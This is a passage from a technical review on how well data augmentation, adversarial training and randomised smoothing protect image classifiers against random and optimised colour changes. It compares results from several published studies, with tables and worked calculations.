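PixMix removes 64% of the baseline's errors on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, but only 10% of its errors under attack. AutoAugment and Mixup improve accuracy on corrupted pictures and lower it under attack. On ImageNet, attacks with the same limit reduced every method that Hendrycks and colleagues tested to zero accuracy, so they left those results out of their tables.

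By comparison, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy against 20-step PGD with a limit four times as large.

Most of PixMix's small gain seems to come from its feature visualisations. On CIFAR-100, mixing in only these pictures gave 8.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 4.5% for the colour fractals alone. The black-and-white fractals of FractalDB gave 1.8%, which is worse than the baseline. When Hendrycks and colleagues made new visualisations for the current model during training, accuracy rose to 9.4%. Feature visualisations come from a gradient search, so they may contain patterns similar to those an attacker adds, though the experiments don't test this explanation.

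In 2025, Yoo and Yoon tested a wider range of augmentations by running PGD under both norms against models trained on four datasets. The table shows their L2 results as accuracies, converted from error rates.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | tinyImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22.3% | 1.3% | 42.1% | 23.8% |
| AugMix | 29.3% | 7.2% | 38.9% | 23.9% |
| RandAugment | 23.7% | 4.1% | 41.1% | 23.9% |
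| PixMix | 34.8% | 9.9% | 36.4% | 24.6% |
| DeepAugment | 8.9% | 1.6% | 47.1% | 24.6% |
| StyleAug | 8.9% | 0.3% | 16.5% | 12.3% |

On CIFAR-10, PixMix adds 20 points on random corruptions and 12 under the L2 attack. On ImageNet, the gain from augmentation nearly disappears under attack. DeepAugment improves accuracy by 12.7 points on corrupted images but by only 0.8 on attacked ones.

tinyImageNet has the clearest conflict between the two kinds of robustness. PixMix improves accuracy on its corrupted pictures by 13.1 points, more than any other method, but lowers accuracy under the L2 attack by 5.7 points. StyleAug does much worse than the baseline under attack on all four datasets, which is a poor sign for the idea that replacing textures and colours makes a model generally harder to fool.

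None of these gains survives the L-infinity attack. No augmented model kept more than 0.6% accuracy on any dataset, and on CIFAR-10 all five did worse than the baseline's 1.5%. In the 2021 experiments, PixMix kept 17.9% on CIFAR-10 and the baseline kept 8.7%. Both did better than in Yoo and Yoon's experiments, so Yoo and Yoon's attack was evidently harsher for their models.

Yoo and Yoon see their results as support for the theory that augmentations help when they produce many pictures close to the originals. The L2 results on tinyImageNet are hard to reconcile with that theory, because AugMix produces many such pictures and still loses 3.2 points. Yoo and Yoon acknowledge that they did not try more sophisticated attacks, which could only lower the accuracies further.

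### How little of UA2 concerns colour

Few of the eight core attacks involve much recolouring. Glitch comes closest, since it shifts the colour channels, but it first greys the picture and cuts it into bars. Kaleidoscope adds coloured shapes that hide parts of the object. JPEG can change colours along with everything else, and Pixel averages them within blocks. Elastic only moves parts of the picture, while Gabor, Snow and Wood lay patterns over it.

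Under Glitch, accuracy is 0.4% for the plain ResNet-50, 2.5% with CutMix, 12.2% with L2 adversarial training and 14.4% with L-infinity adversarial training. Kaufmann and colleagues give no separate Glitch figures for AugMix, DeepAugment or Mixup, and their tables include no ResNet-50 trained with colour jitter or stylised images.

UA2 would also be a poor way to judge colour jitter, because a model could resist recolouring well and still have a low score. If jittering hue over a wide range raised accuracy under Glitch by 40 points and changed nothing else, UA2 would rise by only five points, because Glitch is one of its eight attacks. The HSV attack, which changes hue and saturation directly, isn't included in the score.

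## What happens when augmented models face recolouring itself?

Models trained on random recolourings handle other random recolourings much better. In a 2020 study of nine networks, random colour mixing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points, and training on the same kind of mixing recovered about 20 of them. There is much less evidence on optimised recolourings, and nearly all of it concerns adversarially trained models. In the closest test of random recolouring as a defence against an optimised attack, it helped one model a lot and another not at all. There seem to be no published results for an AugMix or PixMix model under ReColorAdv or any other recolouring attack with thousands of settings.

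### Training and testing on random colour mixing

Kantipudi, Dubey and Chakraborty (2020), in *Color Channel Perturbation Attacks for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks*, recoloured pictures by mixing their red, green and blue channels. The new red value of a pixel is

$$R' = s\,\frac{\alpha_1 R+\alpha_2 G+\alpha_3 B}{3}+b$$

and the new green and blue values have three weights each of their own. The program draws all nine weights at random between 0 and 1 and uses them for every pixel in the picture. The constants s and b adjust contrast and brightness. They are 2 and 0 for CIFAR-10, and 1 and 30 for the other two datasets in the study.

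With the CIFAR-10 constants, weights of (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) for red, (0.3, 0.8, 0.5) for green and (0.6, 0.1, 0.7) for blue turn the red truck pixel (210, 60, 60) into (150, 94, 116), a dull pink. Dull colours are typical because each new channel is a blend of the same three old ones. A strong teal is possible only if the weights for the new red channel are all close to zero and the others are high.

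Kantipudi and colleagues call this an attack, although the program never queries the model. They tested it on CIFAR-10, Caltech256 (about 30,600 photographs in 257 categories) and tinyImageNet. They then added randomly mixed pictures to the training set and retrained the networks. The table gives accuracy before and after retraining. The accuracies on recoloured pictures are averages over 30 trials in which every test picture got its own random weights.

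| Dataset | Network | Clean, before | Clean, after | Recoloured, before | Recoloured, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 93.6% | 91.4% | 75.9% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 91.4% | 90.2% | 77.6% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 92.7% | 90.6% | 56.5% | 88.7% |
| Caltech256 | VGG19 | 50.4% | 52.6% | 28.0% | 40.1% |
| Caltech256 | ResNet-18 | 66.7% | 64.9% | 41.6% | 63.4% |
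| Caltech256 | DenseNet-121 | 64.8% | 62.6% | 38.6% | 60.6% |
| tinyImageNet | VGG16 | 42.6% | 43.7% | 14.1% | 33.8% |
| tinyImageNet | ResNet-101 | 59.2% | 59.7% | 26.7% | 51.8% |
| tinyImageNet | DenseNet-121 | 62.5% | 63.4% | 31.1% | 55.5% |

(For DenseNet-121 on Caltech256, the paper also gives a clean accuracy of 63.4% after training. That is the network's tinyImageNet figure, so it is probably a copying slip.)

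Accuracy on recoloured pictures rose for all nine networks. It ended within two points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and eight to ten points below it on tinyImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by only one to two points on CIFAR-10 and rose slightly on tinyImageNet. The paper's headline gain of 63% is relative.

Some of the loss before retraining on Caltech256 and tinyImageNet probably comes from lower contrast, not just changed colours. With the constants used for these two datasets, average weights turn white into a grey of about 157 and black into a grey of 30, which halves the contrast.

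On CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 lost 36 points to colour mixing and ResNet-56 lost only 14. Differences in training and preprocessing may matter as much here as the architecture. ResNet-56's ordinary training already included random shifts of the colour channels, and its preprocessing normalised each picture. DenseNet-121's training only moved, rotated, zoomed or mirrored the pictures.

### Why these gains don't establish worst-case protection

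The training and test colours in this study come from the same random process. The results show that a network can learn to handle the kind of mixing it trains on, but Kantipudi and colleagues do not report searching for the nine weights that produce the most harmful mixture.

A harsher version of the random test applied one set of weights to the whole test set, and was repeated with 30 sets. The worst set lowered the original DenseNet-121's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 37.8%. After training on mixed colours, the lowest accuracy was 88.2%. This is a large improvement, but the test doesn't cover an attacker who chooses different colours for each picture.

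The published averages are consistent with very different results against such an attacker. After training, DenseNet-121 averaged 88.8% over the 30 sets, 1.8 points below its clean accuracy. An attacker free to pick the worst of the 30 sets for each picture would leave accuracy at about 88% if every set fooled the network on the same 1.8% of pictures. If every set fooled it on different pictures, the losses would add up to 53 points and accuracy would be 37%. These estimates ignore pictures that the network gets wrong when clean and right when recoloured. The true figure probably lies in between, though 30 sets cover very little of a continuous range of colours.

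The benefit also didn't carry over reliably to a gradient attack on individual pixels. Under that attack, the new training raised DenseNet-121's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 67.4% to 75.1%, but lowered it on Caltech256 from 63.6% to 60.4%.

### Random colour changes and larger models

More recent work tests far larger models, but still with random colour changes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compares 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. Four of its tests change the hue, saturation, contrast or brightness of every picture in the ImageNet validation set, with one random draw per picture.

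Their overall score also covers two kinds of geometric overlay, manipulations with added objects, ImageNet-C and artistic renditions. Averaged over these six groups, the share of correctly labelled pictures that a model got wrong after distortion was 3.2 points lower with each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower with each tenfold increase in model size. Larger models usually have larger training sets, and when Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the drop associated with data shrank to about half a point, while the drop associated with size was still 12.5.

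Random colour changes make up only one sixth of this score, so the trend may not hold for hue. The 36 models also differ in architecture, training objective and data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of augmentation. The score measures only average-case robustness, and Zimmerli and colleagues name gradient-based attacks as future work.

One of their experiments does test whether training with particular colours generalises to others. They continued training ResNet-50 models for three epochs on ImageNet, with half the pictures under a semi-transparent geometric mask in one or two colour schemes. The models then coped with masks of new shapes, sizes and angles, but not with masks in new colours. This is only indirect evidence about recolouring, because the experiment changed the colour of the mask and not of the object. Still, it gives reason to doubt that training on a narrow range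 of colours will prepare a model for other colours.

### Optimised hue, saturation, brightness and contrast

Hsiung and colleagues report the best set of results on optimised colour changes. Their gradient attack can shift hue anywhere on the colour wheel but can change saturation, brightness and contrast only modestly.

They compared a standard ResNet-50 with three adversarially trained ones. Two of these trained against L-infinity attacks, one by the method of Mądry and colleagues and the other by a faster method. The third trained on the composite attack itself, including rotation and an L-infinity attack. These are the ImageNet accuracies, with a separate attack for each colour change:

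| Training | Clean | Hue | Saturation | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 50.9% | 72.5% | 69.2% | 71.8% |
| L-infinity | 62.4% | 38.1% | 58.4% | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| L-infinity, fast method | 53.8% | 27.8% | 48.0% | 42.0% | 44.0% |
| Composite attack | 60.0% | 51.0% | 58.1% | 57.7% | 58.1% |

On ImageNet, training on the composite attack makes a model much more stable under hue shifts. The hue attack fools it on about 18% of the pictures it had classified correctly, compared with 34% for the standard model. But its clean accuracy is 16 points lower, so the two models are about equally accurate under the hue attack. The standard model is still much more accurate when the attack changes only saturation, brightness or contrast.

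Composite training helps when the attacker combines changes. Against hue and saturation changes together, the standard model keeps 45.8% accuracy and the composite-trained model keeps 48.2%. Against all four colour changes plus rotation, they keep about 21% and 39% respectively.

On CIFAR-10, how much composite training helps against hue attacks alone depends on the network. It raises a Wide ResNet's accuracy under attack from 75.8% to 82.3%, but a ResNet-50 reaches 81.2% with it and 81.8% with standard training. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, hue attacks reduce even the standard network's accuracy only from 95.4% to 93.3%, as one would expect when the label doesn't depend on colour.

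All these accuracies are upper bounds, since the coarse hue search can miss harmful hues. The printed formula also clips hues at the end of the hue range, whereas Hosseini and Poovendran's attack wraps them around. If the code follows the formula as printed, every hue shifted past the end becomes red, so the attack can't produce some simple rotations of the colour wheel.

### L-infinity training makes hue attacks more effective

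L-infinity training beats ordinary training by a wide margin on ImageNet-UA's eight attacks, but does worse against the hue attack. The L-infinity model's lower clean accuracy explains only part of this. On ImageNet, the hue attack causes errors on 40% of the pictures the L-infinity model had classified correctly, compared with 34% for the standard model. On CIFAR-10, the figures for ResNet-50 are 19% and 14%.

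Shamsabadi and colleagues found something similar on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer ResNet. They tested ordinary training, a special loss that constrains the network's internal features, and that loss combined with adversarial training against L-infinity attacks. The figures are the shares of pictures on which each attack succeeded:

| Training | L-infinity attack | Hue and saturation shift | ColorFool |
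|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9% | 86.7% | 99.4% |
| Special loss | 56.0% | 89.6% | 100.0% |
| Special loss and adversarial training | 50.0% | 96.6% | 99.9% |

The combined defence nearly halved the success rate of the L-infinity attack, but made the hue and saturation shift succeed more often. Kantipudi and colleagues also report that training on adversarial images made their networks less accurate under colour mixing. Three groups using different networks and attacks have observed the same side effect.

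L-infinity training gives little protection against large hue shifts because they change pixel values by far more than the small limit used in training. This doesn't explain why L-infinity-trained models are more vulnerable to hue shifts than ordinary models.

Better L-infinity defences don't fix the problem either. *CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022), a leaderboard for the composite attack, compared ten leading L-infinity defences on CIFAR-10. Their ranking under AutoAttack had a correlation of only 0.16 with their ranking under colour changes and rotation, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. A very large network trained with 100 million extra synthetic pictures kept 66.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 17.4% under colour changes and rotation. A network trained on the composite attack kept 41.9% under AutoAttack and 70.3% under colour changes and rotation.

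### Random recolouring against an optimised attack

None of these comparisons of ImageNet models tests whether random colour augmentation protects against an optimised colour attack. Hsiung and colleagues come closest in a smaller CIFAR-10 experiment. Before training, they applied random amounts of the four colour changes and rotation, in random order, to the training pictures. They then used L-infinity adversarial training on these pictures for a Wide ResNet, starting either from a standard network or from one already trained with TRADES, an L-infinity method that also rewards consistent predictions.

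The table compares these two networks with their starting points and with a network trained on the composite attack. In the last column, the attacker optimises the amounts and order of the colour changes and rotation.

| Training | Clean | Colour changes and rotation, optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.0% | 29.9% |
| Standard, then L-infinity training on randomly altered pictures | 88.1% | 28.5% |
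| TRADES | 84.9% | 8.1% |
| TRADES, then L-infinity training on randomly altered pictures | 85.4% | 47.5% |
| Composite attack | 83.4% | 67.8% |

Hsiung and colleagues conclude that optimising the training distortions is essential, and the composite-trained network is 20 points ahead of the best alternative. But the random changes still raised the TRADES network's accuracy under attack from 8.1% to 47.5% without lowering its clean accuracy. This closed about two thirds of the gap to the composite-trained network.

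The other network ended slightly below the standard one it started from. L-infinity training probably cancelled the benefit of the random colours there, since it tends to make networks more vulnerable to hue changes. But that can't be the full explanation, because the TRADES network trained the same way and did much better.

Random recolouring can probably do more than this experiment shows, because the altered pictures were made before training, whereas colour jitter normally draws new colours each time a picture comes up. A cleaner comparison would also leave out rotation and the L-infinity training, and add only colour jitter to a standard network. Still, the TRADES result is the strongest evidence that random colour changes can help against an optimised attack with only a few settings.

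### Recoloured pictures made for another model

A quicker test would recolour pictures to fool one model, then show them to a model trained with AugMix or on stylised images. The ColorFool experiments don't include either kind of model, but their transfer results suggest that such a test could make a model look much more robust than it is. ColorFool changed ResNet-50's label on 91.7% of ImageNet pictures when it attacked ResNet-50 itself, but on only 22.3% when the pictures were made to fool ResNet-18 and 11.4% when they were made to fool AlexNet.

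All three tests used the same ResNet-50. It would have looked fairly robust to recolouring if Shamsabadi and colleagues had tested it only on the pictures made for AlexNet. A style-trained model that resists pictures made for an ordinary ResNet-50 might likewise fail when an attacker targets it directly.

Transfer results are still useful for judging the threat from an attacker who has no access to the target model. The hue and saturation shift again transfers better than ColorFool. Pictures it made to attack ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-18 in 54.0% of cases, compared with 34.8% for ColorFool. Evaluations of a defence should therefore include several attacks even in this setting.

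### The missing comparison

Timing explains part of the gap in the evidence. ReColorAdv and ColorFool date from 2019, the same year as AugMix and two years before PixMix. Later work on augmentation mostly used ImageNet-C and Lp attacks, while Hsiung and colleagues compared their defence with other forms of adversarial training. The main papers on augmentation and colour attacks don't report a test of AugMix or PixMix against a recolouring attack with many settings, though one may exist elsewhere.

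The experiment itself would be straightforward:

1. Train the same ResNet-50 with the same recipe in each of these ways: crops and mirror images only, colour jitter with a narrow hue range, colour jitter over the full colour wheel, AugMix, PixMix, and stylised plus ordinary pictures. Repeat each run at least three times and include an adversarially trained model for comparison.
2. Test every model on a fine grid of hue and saturation shifts. With 72 hues and 11 saturation levels, there are 792 versions of each picture. The average over the grid and the share of pictures that survive all 792 versions then measure average-case and worst-case robustness on exactly the same set.
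3. Run ReColorAdv directly against each model with several limits and random starts, and compare it with random colour maps that obey the same limits. ImageNet-UA's HSV attack would add a test in which colours vary from place to place.
4. Repeat the strongest attacks with more steps, and try pictures made for the other models, to check that a high score doesn't just reflect a failed search.
5. Ask people to label a sample of the recoloured pictures, and report accuracy by class, so that lemons recoloured as limes don't count as the model's mistakes.

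These tests require modest compute. On 5,000 pictures, the grid requires about four million model evaluations, and a 300-step run of ReColorAdv requires 1.5 million gradient computations. Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs takes more than 100 million of these. Trained versions of several of these models are already public, so a first comparison would need no new training.

Jitter over the full colour wheel should do best on the grid, because it exposes the model to nearly the same changes during training. AugMix will probably help less, because it has no direct hue shift. ReColorAdv is likely to defeat all the augmented models, because it can fool a network by changing lightness alone, as it did with the greyscale network.

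## Why does random sampling miss the worst colour change, and when does it find it?

Training on random recolourings can leave a model vulnerable to harmful ones. The loss averages over the draws, so a failure that rarely comes up hardly affects it. And if an attack has many settings, random draws almost never land on a harmful combination. With only one or two settings, random draws and simple grids work well, sometimes better than gradients, and for a few colour changes sampling also gives a guarantee.

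### Rare failures in an average

Suppose a model gives the correct label for a red truck a probability of about 90% under most hues, a loss of 0.1. In a narrow band covering 0.1% of the hues, the probability is only 5%, a loss of 3. An attacker will pick a hue from that band, but removing the failure would lower the average loss by only 0.0029. Training could achieve the same reduction by raising the probability on all the other hues by a quarter of a percentage point.

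If the harmful band covered 10% of the hues, removing it would lower the average by 0.29, more than three times what all the other hues contribute together. Averaging therefore gives little weight to a failure only when it is rare. A model with zero loss on every possible draw would have no harmful hues, but real training stops with some loss left, and that loss can still be concentrated in a narrow band.

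### How quickly coverage disappears

A training run of 90 epochs with fresh colour jitter shows the model each picture in 90 random colourings. Suppose an attack has d independent settings, and the model errs only if every setting lies within a particular 10% of its range. One draw hits this region with probability 0.1^d, and the chance that n draws hit it at least once is

$$1-(1-0.1^d)^n$$

| Settings (d) | Chance per draw | Chance over 90 draws | Draws for an even chance |
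|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 99.99% | 7 |
| 2 | 1% | 60% | 69 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 8.6% | 693 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.9% | about 6,900 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 110 million | about 6.9 billion |

This toy model is too pessimistic in that it ignores how networks generalise. A network that has seen a truck in green and in blue will probably recognise it in teal, and what it learns from one truck helps with others. ImageNet has about 1,200 training pictures per class, so 90 epochs give each class about 108,000 draws. If all trucks shared the same harmful region, training would sample it about eleven times with four settings, but almost certainly never with ten.

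The model is also too optimistic because an attacker works on pictures outside the training set, whose harmful colours may differ from those of the training pictures. Harmful regions move while the network learns, so finding one early in training may be of little use later.

### Random search against gradient search

When a colour change has many settings, gradient search finds much more damaging versions than random sampling does. In the comparison by Kaufmann and colleagues, accuracy was 74.1% after 1,000 random tries and 7.2% after gradient search. The model and dataset aren't given in their table, but the results can't be for the plain ImageNet ResNet-50, because a single random draw already lowers that model's accuracy to 55.2%. The standard CIFAR-10 model, which scores 7.4% under gradient search, is a much closer match. If it is the right one, 1,000 random tries lower its accuracy by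 about 22 points from the clean score, and at most 80 gradient steps lower it by about 89.

The harm in such attacks probably comes more from many small effects adding up than from one small region. Suppose an attacker can move each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture by up to one unit in either direction, and each full move in the right direction adds one point to a wrong class's score. The gradient gives the right direction for every value, so the attacker gains 3,072 points. Random moves mostly cancel out, so a typical random draw changes the score by only about 32 points, up or down, and the best of 1,000 draws gains a little over 100. Real networks are not this simple, but the example shows why more random tries hardly help.

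### Rotations and shifts, where gradients fail

The result reverses when an attack has only three settings. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let an attacker rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction. They compared one random draw, the worst of ten random draws, 200 gradient steps, and a full grid of 775 versions of each picture (5 × 5 shifts at each of 31 angles). They also trained networks with random rotations and shifts from the same range.

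| Dataset and training | Clean | One random draw | Gradient | Worst of 10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, augmented | 99.5% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.0% | 90.9% | 85.9% | 79.9% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |
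| ImageNet, augmented | 66.0% | 68.6% | 66.1% | 50.6% | 32.9% |

On the standard CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps did slightly less harm than a single random draw. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks, where a search that only climbs gets stuck. Ten random draws do much better because each starts from a new point.

Failures also cluster on certain pictures. If every CIFAR-10 picture had the same 61% chance of surviving a random draw, only 0.7% would survive ten draws, but 20.1% do.

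Random augmentation raised accuracy on the grid by 70 points on MNIST and 56 on CIFAR-10, but by only 1.5 on ImageNet. (The paper's introduction calls the CIFAR-10 gain marginal, which doesn't match its own table.) The ImageNet figure understates the improvement, because clean accuracy fell by ten points. Of the pictures that the network labels correctly when clean, the share it also labels correctly on the grid rose from 41% to 50%. The gain in grid accuracy was larger when Engstrom and colleagues put a black border around every picture, so that rotation cut nothing off. Augmentation then raised grid accuracy on ImageNet from 15.4% to 28.5%.

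Thin coverage of the possible settings can't explain the poor ImageNet result. For a significant fraction of pictures, at least 20% of the grid positions fool the network, and 90 random draws would almost always hit a region that large. Against rotation alone, which has a single setting, augmentation raised ImageNet accuracy only from 45.0% to 47.3%. Drawing from a wider range in training didn't help much either, and accuracy on the full grid was 33.9%. The network was probably trained on plenty of harmful rotations but didn't learn to handle them on new pictures. The toy model makes the opposite error on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where augmentation worked even with three settings.

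A small number of settings makes good protection possible but doesn't ensure it. Worst-case accuracy is therefore worth measuring for colour jitter, even when the training range covers every hue. In the same experiments, training on the worst of several draws does better than plain augmentation, with 52.8% on the ImageNet grid.

### Hue and saturation are smoother than rotation

Results for rotation may not predict results for colour well. *Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation* (Stangl, Arvinte and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on WinCLIP, a system that detects scratches and cracks in photographs of objects. WinCLIP uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to give every pixel an anomaly score. The paper's main measure is the chance that a defective pixel scores higher than a sound one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

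They first applied the same change to all test pictures of an object and swept through its range. The score varied smoothly with hue and saturation, but small rotations could change it abruptly by up to three points. A hue shift shared by all pictures could still change the score by up to 15 points for objects such as pills and metal nuts, and by up to 40 for a type of macaroni in VisA, the harder of their two datasets. It had no effect on screws, because those photographs are grey.

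These curves average over many pictures, which hides sudden changes on individual ones. They suggest that harmful hues usually form wide bands, but they don't rule out narrow ones.

Stangl and colleagues then searched for the worst rotation, hue and saturation for each picture separately, with at most 200 gradient steps and five starting points, and found that the restarts were crucial. With one version of CLIP, the score fell from 80.1% to 59.8% on the easier dataset and from 76.4% to 40.3% on VisA, although these figures include rotation. Searches over colour alone generally found larger drops than searches that involved rotation. Adding rotation to a colour attack only gives the attacker more options, so a smaller drop means that the search missed the worst case. They attribute this to rotation's uneven loss surface.

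The study supports using gradient search with restarts for hue. Hsiung and colleagues' ten-step attack may have needed those restarts. The study doesn't test colour augmentation. CLIP models usually train with little of it, partly because some captions mention colours.

### Grids over one or two settings

When only one setting varies, such as hue, an evaluator can test an evenly spaced grid instead of choosing a search method. A grid of 72 hues, five degrees apart, hits every harmful band that is at least five degrees wide, while 72 random hues would hit a five-degree band only 63% of the time. Adding 11 saturation levels brings the grid to 792 combinations, and with four or five settings it becomes too large to test.

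A grid can still miss a band narrower than its spacing. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) mentions a method, VeriVis, that avoids this by checking every possible outcome when a transformation has finitely many. In principle this works for hue, because ordinary image files store colours as whole numbers. As the hue turns full circle, one pixel can take at most 6 × 255 = 1,530 different colours. The 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture may change at different angles, so the full circle yields at most about 1.6 million different pictures.

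Checking them all would find the exact worst hue shift for that picture, but it would take as many model evaluations as running the grid of 792 versions on about 2,000 pictures. For most purposes, a fine grid followed by a closer search around the worst hues is good enough, though it can't guarantee that no untested hue is worse.

### Randomised smoothing

A grid check covers only the pictures in the test set. Randomised smoothing deals with each new picture as it arrives, by making random recolouring part of the classifier:

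1. Draw many random recolourings of the incoming picture.
2. Let the network classify each one.
3. Average the results and output the class with the highest average.

This kind of voting can help even without a proof. When Engstrom and colleagues took a majority vote over random rotations and shifts, their augmented ImageNet network's worst-case accuracy on the grid rose from 32.9% to 44.5%, a far larger gain than the augmentation itself had given. Its clean accuracy rose from 66.0% to 72.4%.

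The proof rests on overlap. Suppose the program adds a random brightness offset from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and an attacker has already added an offset b. The total offset then follows the same bell curve, moved by b. If b is small compared with σ, the old and new curves overlap heavily. The network therefore votes on mostly the same range of brightness as before, and the result can't change much. For changes that simply add up in this way, Hao and colleagues give the largest change that is certain not to alter the predicted class:

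$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here p_A is a lower bound on the average score of the leading class, p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.3, the radius is 0.49 when p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, but only 0.25 when p_A = 0.80 and p_B = 0.20. Smoothing can therefore certify a large radius only if the network classifies random recolourings accurately, and colour augmentation is an obvious way to train it to do so.

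Because the program estimates p_A from a sample, the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. Suppose the network gives the same label to all of 1,000 random versions. At 99.9% confidence, the lower bound on p_A is then about 0.993, which limits the guaranteed radius to 0.74 for σ = 0.3, however good the network is.

Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that a model labels correctly and whose guarantee covers the whole chosen range. It is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, whereas accuracy under an attack is an upper bound. On ImageNet, *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) reports a certified accuracy of 69% for a smoothed ResNet-50 under brightness offsets of up to 0.4 in either direction, and 68% under contrast factors between 0.6 and 1.4. Hsiung and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 kept 69.2% accuracy under a brightness attack and 71.8% under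 a contrast attack, both with narrower ranges, but a stronger search might have lowered those figures.

Hao and colleagues certify 82.5% accuracy under brightness and contrast changes on CIFAR-10. When they attacked brightness using gradients that accounted for the random smoothing, accuracy was 85.9%, so the guarantee is close to what an attacker could achieve. The same kind of attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 9.6%, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

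AugMix still does better on random brightness changes. Hao and colleagues report 82.4% for AugMix and 72.1% for their smoothed model on the brightness corruption in the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C. They don't report a result for AugMix under the brightness attack. The smoothed model's 72.1% is below its certified 82.5%, which suggests that the benchmark changes brightness by a different formula from the one they certified. If so, the certificate doesn't automatically cover the benchmark's changes.

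### A special case for hue

Hue allows a stronger guarantee because the colour wheel has no ends. If the program draws hue shifts evenly from the whole wheel, the network sees the same distribution of colours even after an attacker shifts the picture's hue by 140 degrees. Apart from rounding and sampling error, the average prediction is the same for every hue shift, so the smoothed model's worst-case accuracy equals its average-case accuracy.

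However, the model can no longer use the overall hue, so it would give a lemon and an otherwise identical lime the same label. If a network recognises trucks in only a third of all hues, the vote might also misclassify every truck, including the red ones the network used to get right.

### Guarantees for an average instead of a picture

Smoothing can be cheaper if a guarantee for the whole test distribution is enough. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, use a single random recolouring per picture and limit the average size of the attacker's changes, ε. With normally distributed smoothing, accuracy can fall by at most

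$$\psi(\varepsilon)=\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where erf is the error function. If the average change is half of σ, the maximum loss is about 20 points, so a model with 90% accuracy keeps at least 70%. The attacker may recolour some pictures heavily and leave others alone, so the guarantee doesn't say which pictures are safe.

Kumar and colleagues applied this to colour balance, hue, and combined brightness and saturation shifts on CIFAR-10. For small shifts, the certified accuracy was often higher than an undefended model's accuracy under random shifts, and for hue it almost matched that of a model trained on random hues. The comparison models were tested on random shifts, and the researchers note that an attack could lower those models' accuracy further.

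### Which colour changes smoothing can certify

The basic proofs apply only when two changes in a row equal one change of the same kind. Hue shifts meet this condition, since a shift of 40 degrees followed by one of 30 equals a shift of 70. Gamma correction, which raises each colour value to a power, also meets it, because the two exponents multiply. Kumar and colleagues design their colour shift to meet it too, by scaling each channel by a power of two and then dividing by the largest value to keep every value in range.

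Ordinary brightness changes can break the condition. Adding 102 to a value of 210 gives 255 after clipping, and subtracting 102 then gives 153 instead of 210. Rounding causes smaller errors. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) therefore proposes testing gamma correction against attacks that include the errors from limited colour precision. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) deals with a similar problem for rotations by bounding the error from rounding and interpolation.

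Hao and colleagues extend smoothing to changes that can't be combined into a single change of the same kind, by training another network to approximate them. Their certified accuracy for pixelation on CIFAR-10 is 45.3%, much lower than for brightness and contrast.

None of these methods covers a recolouring attack with thousands of settings. Even if ReColorAdv's colour maps combined in the way these methods require, the normally distributed noise would have to be far too strong. Moving all 49,152 numbers in its grid by 0.06 makes a total change with a Euclidean length of about 13. By the formula above, certifying against that change with scores of 0.99 and 0.01 would require σ of about 5.7. Colour coordinates run only from 0 to 1, so noise that strong would destroy every colour in the picture.

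## Does it help to combine augmentation with adversarial training or a search for hard examples?

Both combinations help, but mostly in tests that involve little recolouring. Training a ResNet-50 on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts, instead of a single random one, raises its worst-case accuracy on ImageNet from 32.9% to 52.8%. Adding PixMix to adversarial training raises UA2 on CIFAR-10 from 37.3% to 45.1%. Adding AugMix or strong colour jitter, however, slightly lowers accuracy under the L-infinity attack used in training.

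### Training on the worst of several draws

In worst-of-k training, the program draws k random alterations of each picture instead of one, runs the model on all of them and trains only on the one with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_k\sim r}\big[\max_{i\le k} L(\theta,A(x,\delta_i),y)\big]\Big]$$

With k = 1, the method is plain augmentation. As k grows, the highest of the k losses approaches the true maximum, so the method approaches adversarial training.

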